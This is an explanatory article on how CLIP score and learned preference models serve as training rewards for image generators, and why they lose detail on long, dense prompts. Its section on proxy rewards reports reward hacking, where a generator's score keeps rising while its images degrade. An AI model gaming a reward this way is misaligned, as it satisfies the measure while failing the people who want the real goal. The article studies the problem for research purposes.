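# CLIP score, ImageReward and HPSv3 as training rewards for text-to-image models, and why they fall short on long, detailed prompts

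## How a score is used to train an image generator

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, and another part of the model turns those numbers into an image. In a diffusion model, this second part starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps, guided throughout by the encoded prompt. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes two other designs now in use. Autoregressive models build the image one small piece at a time, much as a language model writes word by word. Flow-matching models move from noise to image along a straighter path, which can save steps. Developers first train all of these models on large collections of captioned images.

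Many developers then train the generator a second time using an automatic score, a function that takes an image and a prompt and returns a number. This training adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. The score replaces a human judge because a single training step can produce hundreds of images, far more than people could look at.

A judge would look for beauty and for prompt following, which is how fully and correctly an image shows what its prompt asks for. Abdoli and colleagues attribute the difficulty of prompt following to the way generators work. No component stores a discrete fact such as "exactly four objects". Every such requirement has to emerge from a smooth mapping between text and pixels, which suits colour palette and overall composition much better than counting or spelling.

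### A dense prompt and its claims

The difficulty is greater for dense prompts, which run from about a hundred to several hundred words and name many objects, attributes and relations. The 110-word kitchen prompt below is a fairly short one.

> The scene is a narrow kitchen in early morning light. Three blue ceramic mugs stand in a row on a round oak table in the centre, and the middle one has a chipped rim. To the left of the mugs, a grey tabby cat sleeps on a folded newspaper. Behind the table, an elderly woman in a yellow raincoat pours water from a copper kettle into a glass teapot. Two green pears and one red apple lie in a white bowl on the windowsill at the right. A black bicycle with a wicker basket leans against the far wall, under a round clock. A small wooden sign on the door reads "BACK SOON".

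Anyone with the image in hand could check about sixty separate claims.

| Kind | Claims in the kitchen prompt | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | a kitchen; narrow; early morning light | 3 |
| Objects | table, mugs, cat, newspaper, woman, raincoat, kettle, teapot, pears, apple, bowl, windowsill, bicycle, basket, clock, door, sign | 17 |
| Attributes | table round, oak; mugs blue, ceramic; middle mug chipped; cat grey, tabby; newspaper folded; woman elderly; raincoat yellow; kettle copper; teapot glass; pears green; apple red; bowl white; bicycle black; basket wicker; clock round; sign small, wooden | 20 |
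| Counts | three mugs; two pears; one apple | 3 |
| Positions | table in the centre; mugs on the table; mugs in a row; cat left of the mugs; cat on the newspaper; woman behind the table; fruit in the bowl; bowl on the windowsill; windowsill at the right; bicycle against the far wall; basket on the bicycle; clock above the bicycle; sign on the door | 13 |
| Actions | cat sleeps; woman wears the raincoat; woman pours water from kettle into teapot | 3 |
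| Text | sign reads "BACK SOON" | 1 |

Someone else might split the prompt differently and count fifty or seventy claims. Either way, an image with four mugs, or with copper mugs and a blue kettle, contradicts only one or two of them and matches the rest. A score used to train a generator to follow prompts has to drop noticeably for an error that small.

### How much of a long prompt reaches the picture

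Image generators are now commonly trained on long captions. For its pre-training images, *Lens* (2026) uses a captioning instruction that specifies one paragraph of under 500 words, covering the salient objects with their attributes, relations and possibly counts, accurately enough to reconstruct the image. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a short, a medium and a long caption for each image, with the long ones averaging 235 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *i1* (2026), generators trained on longer captions tended to be stronger, but different captioning models wrote the caption sets, so length may not be the cause. Users can also write long prompts. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, intended for making slides, posters and infographics.

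Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DETAILMASTER*, measured how much of a long, detailed prompt appears in the generated image. They started with photographs that people had captioned in detail and kept those with more than four main "characters", which could be people, animals or objects. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input, helped to extract four kinds of detail: the characters' attributes, their places on a nine-cell grid, the scene's background, light and style, and the relations between characters. A language model then added these details to the captions, producing 4,116 prompts that averaged 284.89 tokens, with 37,165 attributes and 18,526 relations to check. Two experts examined 400 samples and judged 93.6% faithful to the source photograph and 97.5% consistent with the finished prompt. A smaller VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, checked the generated images.

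| Generator (accuracy, %) | Object attributes | Animal attributes | Person attributes | Locations | Relations | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.8 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 48.6 | 46.2 | 33.0 | 33.6 | 40.0 | 89.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 51.5 | 45.8 | 34.9 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.4 | 47.8 | 34.2 | 44.7 | 50.8 | 96.7 |
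| GPT Image-1 | 59.4 | 48.0 | 40.4 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 97.5 |

The newer generators in the table get the setting right almost every time but get about half of its contents wrong, mostly by leaving things out. When Jiao and colleagues counted only the characters that appeared in the image, GPT Image-1's accuracy on people's attributes rose from 40.4% to 94.1%. The ratio of these two figures implies that about 57% of those attributes belonged to people the checker did not find in the image. The true share is probably lower, because a 7-billion-parameter checker will miss some people who appear small. Still, on the kitchen prompt, a missing bicycle would be a more typical failure than one in the wrong colour.

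Jiao and colleagues found that accuracy also fell as prompts grew from under 250 tokens to over 400, in all ten generators they compared on prompt length. Longer prompts name more things, so the effects of length and crowding are hard to separate. The causes Jiao and colleagues propose include text encoders with tight input limits and very short training captions. Captions in COCO, a standard collection, average 10.5 tokens. The training captions seem to be the larger factor, because ParaDiffusion, which was trained on dense prompts, beat DeepFloyd IF on almost every measure even though both accept equally long input.

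Evidence on later generators is more mixed, and the size of the shortfall depends on the test. Huang, Lin and Du (2026), in *Long-Text-to-Image Generation via Compositional Prompt Decomposition*, ran the same benchmark on Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, and found only 40.5% of the characters present. Their method, which splits the encoded prompt into parts and merges the generator's predictions for each part, raised this to 46.8%. On the long English prompts of *UniGenBench++* (2025), however, Qwen-Image scores 83.9 out of 100 overall and 66.8 on logical reasoning.

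Abdoli and colleagues tested commercial generators of 2026 on the 48 hardest prompts from about 7,000 photograph descriptions. One language model wrote a weighted checklist for each image, and another applied it. Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The two leaders lost points mainly for miscounted objects and broken geometry. The study was small and had no human raters, and its automatic judge scored at least one image inconsistently, marking the lettering on a mailbox as exactly right while also deducting points for garbled lettering on the same sign.

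Image generators do worse on tests of exact constraints, whatever the length of the prompt. Nano Banana Pro leads the closed generators in *GenOlympiad* (2026) with a strict score of 23.9 out of 100, and GPT-Image-2.5 gets 14.9. In *LogicVal* (2026), each prompt states a number of objects and a logical condition on them. GPT-Image-2 succeeds 58% of the time, and 83% if the evaluation ignores wrong object counts, so counting, at least, is still a weak point of strong generators.

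### Three uses of a score

The simplest use leaves the generator alone. Best-of-n selection draws $n$ images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}} r(x,c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ an image and $r$ the score. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed the top-ranked of 64 images under each of several scores. Suppose a generator has a one-in-fifty chance of getting the whole kitchen prompt right. A batch of 64 then has about a 73% chance of containing at least one correct image, and the method succeeds if the score ranks a correct image first. It requires generating 64 images for every one delivered, which is why Xu and colleagues went on to change the generator itself.

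Their method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), sends the score's gradient into the generator. The score is a neural network, so one can compute how a slight change in each pixel would raise or lower it, and pass that information back to the generator's weights. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from noise and denoise up to a randomly chosen late step, between the 30th and the 40th of 40, without tracking gradients.
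2. Take one more step with gradients on, and predict the finished image from there.
3. Score the predicted image against the prompt.
4. Adjust the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score.

Xu and colleagues chose the late window after plotting scores across the denoising steps. Every image scored low up to step 15, and the scores didn't separate good images from poor ones until about step 30. Training on the last step alone was very unstable. The researchers also mixed in ordinary training on captioned images to prevent overfitting. ReFL needs a differentiable score, and it trains the generator toward any pixel change that raises that score, whether or not a person would notice or like the change.

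Reinforcement learning needs only the score's value, so it also works with scores that have no usable gradient. In group-relative training (GRPO) and its variants, the generator makes several images for the same prompt and the algorithm compares them. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) drew 32 captions per iteration, most of them between 200 and 400 words long, and generated 8 images for each. It scored all 256 images and subtracted the average of each group of eight from the scores in that group to get each image's advantage. The update makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Training took about 100 hours on 32 GPUs for one generator, Z-Image, and 200 for another.

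If a prompt asks for a bicycle in a kitchen and only one of eight generated pictures includes it, training should make the generator more likely to draw the bicycle. This happens only if that picture scores higher than the others. If it has duller light and the score gives more weight to lighting than to the bicycle, the update will make the generator less likely to draw the bicycle.

### The objective and the penalty for drift

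Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the usual aim of reinforcement learning on a generator as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D},\,x\sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the generator's weights and $p_\theta(\cdot|c)$ is the distribution of images it produces from prompt $c$. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of images generated from prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The second term penalizes drift from a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the generator as it was before this training. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log p_\theta(x|c)-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)$ over the images that the generator now makes. It is zero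 when nothing has changed and grows large when the generator often makes images that the original would almost never have made. The weight $\beta$ controls how much the penalty counts relative to the reward.

A generator free to take on any distribution would reach the optimum at

$$p^{*}(x|c)\;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model makes two images equally often, and one scores a single point higher than the other. The higher-scoring image ends up about 2.7 times as frequent as the other with $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as frequent with $\beta=0.1$. The effect is the same whether the extra point comes from a correct bicycle or from an error in the score.

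A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from an inaccurate score but also limits learning. According to *GARDO* (2025), staying near the original model slows progress because that model is usually flawed, and a constant penalty keeps the generator from learning to make good images that the original never produced.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

An automatic score optimised in place of human judgement is called a proxy reward because it only approximates that judgement. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving, or while harming, what its designers wanted it to measure. *GARDO* gives a stricter, formal definition. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy, $R$ the true goal and $J(\pi,R)$ the average of $R$ over the images from a generator $\pi$. Hacking occurs if some generator that maximises $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ has a lower $J(\pi,R)$ than the reference model. *Pareto-Guided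 Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the practical symptom as scores that increase while people judge the images to be worse. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a case in which image quality collapsed around step 160 while the score kept rising.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each reward captures only some aspects of quality, such as aesthetic appeal or agreement with the prompt, so it can be hacked. Training can raise the score while making images worse in ways the reward doesn't measure.

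### Why a good ranking does not make a good teacher

The case for using a particular score often rests on how well it ranks finished models. Xu and colleagues had people rank six generators on 100 prompts, and ImageReward's average scores put the six in exactly the same order. On single pairs of images, the same score picked the one people preferred 65.14% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. (Annotators agreed with one another on only 65.3% of pairs, so part of the gap reflects differences in taste.)

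Both results can be true because averaging makes the ranking of generators much more reliable. Each generator's score was a mean over 1,000 images, which shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 32. The six generators also differed widely in quality, with the best winning 507 comparisons and the worst 74. In training, the score has to distinguish between a few images that one generator made from the same prompt, and these are likely to be much more alike than images from six different generators.

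Averaging scores does not remove a systematic error, such as a preference for saturated colour. The error may go unnoticed when the score is used to rank generators, since it affects the order only if some generators use more saturated colour than others. Training can make the error large, because the generator can keep adding saturation as long as the score rewards it. Its images then become less like those on which the score was checked against human judgements, and good agreement on those images does not guarantee good agreement on the new ones. Best-of-$n$ selection carries less of this risk because every candidate still comes from the original generator, but a larger $n$ makes it more likely that the selected image is one the score overrates.

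*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats ranking models, choosing between two images and grading a single image as separate tasks, and finds that a metric may do better on one than on another. Choosing accurately between two images is not enough for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward if that reward gives the candidates nearly equal scores, whereas for best-of-n selection perfect accuracy is always optimal.

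### The families of scores

CLIP score (2021) turns the image and the text into one list of numbers each and measures how similar the two lists are. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 (all 2023) are reward models, which are networks trained to score an image for a given prompt. They learned from preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt and a label for the one people preferred. HPSv3 (2025) also learned from such pairs, but it starts from a much larger vision-language model (VLM). VisionReward (2024), UnifiedReward and RewardDance (both 2025) fine-tune a VLM to answer questions about an image or to generate a grade for it. TIFA and DSG (both 2023) use a language model to split the prompt into questions, which a VLM then answers from the image. PromptEcho (2026) uses a VLM without further training to compute how probable the words of the prompt are, given the image.

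## CLIP score and what it loses on a long prompt

CLIP score is the oldest of these scores and the simplest to compute. It relies on CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used the model to measure how well a caption fits a picture. The measure was meant to grade captioning systems by comparing different captions for the same picture, whereas training a generator involves comparing different pictures for the same prompt.

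### How the score works

CLIP consists of two separate networks. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, the image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and condenses the whole into one vector, a list of 512 numbers. The text encoder splits the caption into tokens and condenses them into another vector of 512 numbers. Neither network has access to the other's input. The comparison happens only at the end, as the cosine of the angle between the text vector $t$ and the image vector $v$:

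$$\cos(t,v)=\frac{t\cdot v}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x,c)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(t,v),\,0)$$

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and the values they saw were generally between 0 and about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1 without changing which of two images scores higher.

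The cosine measures agreement between text and image only because of how OpenAI trained the encoders. Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(t_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(t_i,v_j)/\tau}}$$

together with the same expression with texts and images exchanged. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in cosine count. The loss falls when each caption is closer to its own picture than to the other pictures in the batch. It contains no term for whether the caption is correct in every detail.

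Researchers still use CLIP score as a training reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained two generators on it with reinforcement learning. Over 300 iterations the score, apparently the plain cosine, rose from 0.2250 to 0.3431 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.2275 to 0.3029 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The starting scores were probably low because both generators ran without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for strengthening the prompt's influence on the image. The researchers also trained on an equally weighted combination of CLIP score, HPSv2.1, which stands in for human preference, and GenEval, which checks whether an image meets the prompt's compositional constraints. CLIP score then rose less, to 0.2896 and 0.2772 respectively.

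On a dense prompt, however, much of the content has little or no effect on the score.

### Text after the 77th token

CLIP's text encoder has a learned vector for each of 77 token positions and none for any later position. Markers for the start and end of the text occupy two of these, which leaves 75 for the prompt. The usual solution is to cut off the rest, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-CLIP*, did in their tests. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, including punctuation, the encoder keeps

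$$\frac{75}{1.3}\approx 58\ \text{words}$$

In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a test set of prompts that average more than 250 words. CLIP's text encoder would keep about 23% of a 250-word prompt, though the exact share depends on the wording. For example, the captions in Urban-1k, a collection of city photographs, average about 107 words and 131 tokens. At that ratio, about 61 words would fit within the encoder's limit, or 24% of a 250-word prompt.

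Two prompts that differ only after the cut get the same score for any given image. In the kitchen prompt, the cut falls in the fourth sentence, around the elderly woman and her kettle. The fruit, the bicycle, the clock and the sign, which account for 27 of the 60 claims, all come later. A picture that includes the bicycle gets no credit for it and could even score lower, because the bicycle changes the image vector but isn't mentioned in the shortened text.

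### Short training captions

Even among the words before the cut, later ones count for less, because most captions in CLIP's training data were short and the later positions got little training. To estimate how much text the encoder can use, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 similar photographs of city streets, each with a detailed caption of about 101 words, and searched for the right photograph using more and more of each caption. The share of correct matches rose clearly up to about 20 tokens, then very slowly.

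Twenty tokens is about 15 words. In the kitchen prompt, that covers the narrow kitchen, the morning light and the first mention of the mugs.

CLIP made poor use of the later text in long captions. Zhang and colleagues' own model, which they had trained on long captions, kept improving as they added text from the same captions, so the later text did contain usable information. It may still add less than the earlier text, because long captions usually open with a summary, and this could explain part of the slow growth.

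Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, tested the effect of position more directly. They took the first two sentences of detailed captions, on average 46.6 tokens, and put between one and five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. This moves the informative words to later positions without adding anything about the image. Matching got worse in all four CLIP-style models they tested. Swapping the two sentences also made matching worse, with the largest drop, 8.5%, in Google's SigLIP 2. This suggests that the encoder's use of text weakens at twenty tokens, but that this point is not a second cut-off. A claim in the third sentence of a prompt still affects the score, but probably less than it would in the first.

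Short captions also affect the image encoder. Zhang and colleagues point out that a summary caption names only the main things in a picture, so training on it does little to make the encoder represent the rest.

### One vector for every claim

Even if the whole prompt fits into the window and every position works equally well, the text encoder still condenses all sixty claims into a single vector, and the image encoder does the same with the picture.

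A simplified model gives an idea of the consequences. Let each of $n$ claims add one unit vector to the text vector, all at right angles to one another. Let the image vector be a similar sum, in which $m$ claims match and something unrelated replaces each of the others. Then

$$\cos(t,v)=\frac{m}{n}$$

One mistake lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.75 in a four-claim prompt, but only to 0.983 in a sixty-claim prompt. Real cosines rarely go much above 0.4, so the drop for the longer prompt would be less than 0.007 on that scale. In practice it's likely to be even smaller for a minor detail such as a chipped rim, because the main objects have more weight. Showing four mugs instead of three would also lower the cosine less than it does in the model, because "four mugs" and "three mugs" have similar meanings and so presumably similar vectors.

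Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the weakness of CLIP score on long prompts partly to the information lost in this compression. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained a linear classifier to read the colour of a given object from CLIP's vectors for artificial scenes of simple coloured shapes. As they added objects to the scenes, accuracy fell from about 90% to around 60% on the image vectors but stayed above 80% on the text vectors. These figures are all well above the 12% expected from guessing, so the vectors hold a good deal of detail, but the image vector holds it less reliably in a crowded scene. A kitchen with 17 kinds of object is more crowded than most pictures in standard tests.

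Resolution also limits the image vector. When a 1,024-pixel picture is shrunk to 224 pixels, a detail 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 4, and the lettering on a small sign may become illegible. Changing the text encoder can't recover details lost before the picture reaches the image encoder.

### Which colour belongs to which object

A bag-of-words model treats a text as an unordered collection of words, so it represents "a red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball" identically. It loses binding, which is the information about which attribute belongs to which object and how the objects relate to each other. Binding matters a lot in dense prompts because each additional object brings more attributes that a generator could attach to the wrong object. If a prompt asks for a copper kettle and blue mugs, a picture of copper mugs and a blue kettle still matches every word.

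Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested CLIP on more than 50,000 cases. Each case paired a photograph with its correct caption and one or more altered versions of that caption, and CLIP had to give the correct caption the highest similarity to the photograph.

| Test | Example of the choice | CLIP's accuracy | Guessing |
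|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door" | 62% | 50% |
| Relations | "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse" | 63% | 50% |
| Word order, COCO captions | the original or four scrambled versions | 46% | 20% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | the original or four scrambled versions | 59% | 20% |

CLIP is better than chance on all four tests, so "bag of words" is a slight exaggeration, but its accuracy on attributes and relations is low for such easy choices. It averaged only 56% on spatial relations, such as one object being behind another. In Koishigarina and colleagues' artificial scenes, where the wrong caption swapped the attributes of two objects, its accuracy was 50% to 56%.

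Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. To match a caption to its picture, CLIP only has to distinguish it from the other captions in the batch, and these rarely contain the same words in a different order. The words "horse", "grass" and "eating" are usually enough to identify the picture. The researchers checked this explanation by scrambling the words of the captions in two standard search tests, and most models lost little accuracy. A model can therefore do well in training and on these tests without learning that the horse is eating the grass and not the reverse.

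CLIP does encode some binding information. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained their classifiers on scenes with two objects, they could read the colour of a given object correctly from 96% of image vectors and 100% of text vectors. But the two encoders represent binding differently, and the cosine between their vectors does not reflect whether the bindings agree. The binding information therefore doesn't help when CLIP score is the reward, because the generator is trained only on the cosine. Fixing the score may not require new encoders, however, since the information is already in the vectors.

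### What a longer text window repairs

Zhang and colleagues extended CLIP's window from 77 to 248 tokens in their model, Long-CLIP. They kept the first 20 position vectors, which had received enough training, and stretched the other 57 by a factor of four, filling the gaps with intermediate values. They then trained the model briefly on about a million pictures with long captions. The new window holds roughly 190 words, which is enough for the whole kitchen prompt but only 76% of a 250-word prompt.

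When the researchers stretched all the positions evenly and trained on long captions alone, the share of correct matches for short COCO captions fell from 32.7% to 21.8%. Long-CLIP avoids this drop by also matching a short summary of each caption to a simplified version of the image vector. Its share on the same captions rose to 40.4%.

Among later encoders, TULIP replaces the fixed positions with relative ones, which according to *β-CLIP* (2025) allows texts of any length. SmartCLIP learns which parts of the image vector are relevant to a given text. FineLIP adds a step that refines the image and text vectors together. DeBias-CLIP, by Lavoie and colleagues, keeps Long-CLIP's design but changes the training captions by leaving out the opening summary, picking some of the remaining sentences at random and shifting them to later positions. Lavoie and colleagues compared these encoders on three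 collections of detailed captions. The figures below give the share of captions for which the right image ranked first.

| Encoder (larger version, %) | Urban-1k | Long-DCI | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.1 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| Long-CLIP | 86.0 | 52.7 | 78.6 |
| TULIP | 91.1 | 56.4 | 79.1 |
| SmartCLIP | 90.1 | 58.5 | 82.5 |
| FineLIP | 93.9 | 60.7 | 84.4 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 95.2 | 63.4 | 85.6 |

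The cut at 77 tokens is thus largely a solved problem for prompts of up to about 190 words. (Another way round it is to score a long prompt in segments, as Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do with preference models.)

A longer window only partly removes the bias toward early text. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of each caption, Long-CLIP's matching accuracy fell by 9.7%. When they deleted the first sentence, it fell by 17.1%. Much of the remaining bias comes from the training captions. Leaving the summary out of the short training captions raised the smaller model's accuracy on Urban-1k from 82.7% to 92.6%, with the window unchanged. DeBias-CLIP's accuracy still falls by 3.5% after the same sentence swap.

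Long-CLIP accepts longer text but still has to condense all of it into a single vector. Across matching pairs, Lavoie and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.320 between the image and the summary sentence alone, and 0.308 between the image and the full caption, so adding correct detail lowered the score slightly. This suggests that an image scores only a little higher, if at all, for matching a long prompt in full. The encoder may still use the detail, because a search depends on differences between images, which these averages don't show.

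The results in the table are also weak evidence about rewards. A search among a thousand different photographs succeeds if a few details single out the right one, whereas a reward has to distinguish between several pictures of the same kitchen.

There is also little reason to expect a longer window to fix binding, since CLIP confuses attributes even in captions of under ten words, which fit easily into the original window. Most models lost little search accuracy when Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the captions, so high accuracy in a search doesn't prove that a model handles binding.

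Training against altered captions is more promising. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, adding a version of each caption with words swapped so that the model had to prefer the correct arrangement. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes. It reached 86% and 91% on the two word-order tests, though the altered training captions resembled those in the tests. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and trained only a matrix that transforms the text vector before it is compared with the image vector. This raised accuracy from 58% to 95% on their artificial two-object scenes, but the gain was much smaller on the photographs in the attribute test, from 63% to 69%. Both methods improve binding in short captions with a few objects, but neither group tested whether the improvement carries over to prompts with 17 objects.

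### Where CLIP score is good enough

CLIP score is fast to compute. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 image-caption pairs per minute on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, scoring the 256 images in one PromptEcho iteration would take about four seconds.

CLIP score is also smooth, so it provides the gradient that ReFL needs. The smoothness also helps reinforcement learning, because two different images almost never get the same score. Early in training, when no image in a group fully matches the prompt, a strict pass-or-fail check would give them all zero, but CLIP score can still rank a picture of a kitchen above one of a garden if the prompt describes a kitchen.

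CLIP score is good at telling a right caption from a wrong one when the captions are short. Hessel and colleagues tested it on caption pairs in which people had chosen the better caption. When one caption was right for the picture and the other wrong, CLIP score picked the right one 99.3% of the time. In a separate test, the wrong caption differed from the right one in a single noun phrase, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle", and CLIP score picked the right one 87.2% of the time. These captions were short, so the noun phrase made up a large part of the text. CLIP score is therefore a reasonable reward for a generator that often leaves out the main subject of a short prompt.

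Accuracy was much lower when both captions were correct and people merely preferred one. CLIP score agreed with the majority in 56.5% of these cases, and none of the other measures Hessel and colleagues compared exceeded 65.4%. This test is an imperfect guide to training because it varies the caption, not the picture. But it resembles training on dense prompts, where a current generator usually produces pictures that are all broadly right and differ in their details. Wang and colleagues found that, on images made from such prompts, CLIP score chose the picture people preferred 48.51% of the time, no better than guessing.

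## ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2: rewards learned from human choices

CLIP learned from captions, without human judgments of the pictures. Preference models start from the same kind of network and train it further on recorded human choices. The best known date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers still use them and their data despite newer models such as *HPSv3* (2025). Liang and colleagues trained generators with HPSv2.1 as the reward in 2026, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits and tests personal rewards on the choices of 631 users from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore.

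### From choices to a score

The training data are preference pairs. Most preference models treat each choice according to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every image has a score and that people choose the higher-scoring image more often as the gap widens. For two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ made from the same prompt $c$, the probability that people prefer $x_i$ is

$$P(x_i\succ x_j\mid c)=\frac{e^{r(x_i,c)}}{e^{r(x_i,c)}+e^{r(x_j,c)}}=\sigma\big(r(x_i,c)-r(x_j,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

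Training adjusts the network $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $x_w$ is the preferred image of a pair and $x_l$ the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the network gives one kitchen picture a score of 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a person prefers the first. If the person chose the first, the loss is 0.37, and the training step raises the first score and lowers the second. If they chose the second, the loss is 1.17, and the training step pushes the scores in the opposite direction, about twice as hard.

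Training uses only the difference between two pictures' scores on the same prompt, so it doesn't establish whether 1.2 is a good score or how it compares with a 1.2 on another prompt. When people disagree, the best-fitting difference is small. If 65 of 100 people prefer the first picture, the difference is $\ln(0.65/0.35)\approx 0.62$. The label records which picture someone preferred but not the reason, such as a fourth mug in the other picture.

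Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward with this loss. Their annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and a full ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) trained PickScore with a version that also accepts ties. The loss is the same when one image wins, and for a tie it pulls the two scores together.

### Four models and their data

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MPS, which predicts several kinds of preference separately.

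| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | BLIP | CLIP-H | CLIP-H | CLIP-H |
| Human comparisons | 136,892 pairs | 583,747 pairs | 798,090 choices | 918,315 pairs |
| Source of prompts | users' prompts from the DiffusionDB collection | visitors to a web app | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT; COCO captions | DiffusionDB, PromptHero, a design platform, GPT-4 |
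| Prompt length | no average; many examples of 20 to 30 words | no average | one sentence | no average |
| Text limit | not stated | 77 tokens | 77 tokens | 77 tokens, if unchanged from CLIP-H |
| Main image generators | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and XL, Openjourney, DeepFloyd IF, KOLORS |
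| What people judged | match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then an overall ranking | which of two images they preferred for their own prompt | an overall ranking, by looks and match to the prompt | aesthetics, detail quality, match to the prompt, and overall |

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's design, so they still condense the whole prompt into a single vector. ImageReward is built on BLIP and combines text and image features through cross-attention, which lets it relate individual words to parts of the picture. A small network then turns the result into a score. When Xu and colleagues trained both designs on about 8,000 prompts, the BLIP version's pairwise accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

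MPS also uses cross-attention. It takes a list of words describing a kind of preference, such as "quantity, attributes, position, number, location" for prompt following, and masks out the prompt words that have little to do with the list.

On ordinary short prompts, these models can predict which images people prefer. PickScore's accuracy on held-out choices from Pick-a-Pic was 70.5%, compared with 60.8% for CLIP-H and 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts. (Ties earn half points in this test, so guessing gives 56.8%.) Kirstain and colleagues also generated several images per prompt and kept the one each model scored highest. Human raters preferred PickScore's selection over CLIP-H's in 71.3% of comparisons.

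The scores also work as training rewards, though the gain is smaller than when they are used to select images. Xu and colleagues compared both uses with ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Images selected from 64 candidates with ImageReward won 73.3% of comparisons, and single images from a generator trained on ImageReward won 58.4%. With PickScore, the figures were 72.2% and 56.9%.

### Why the choices teach little about dense prompts

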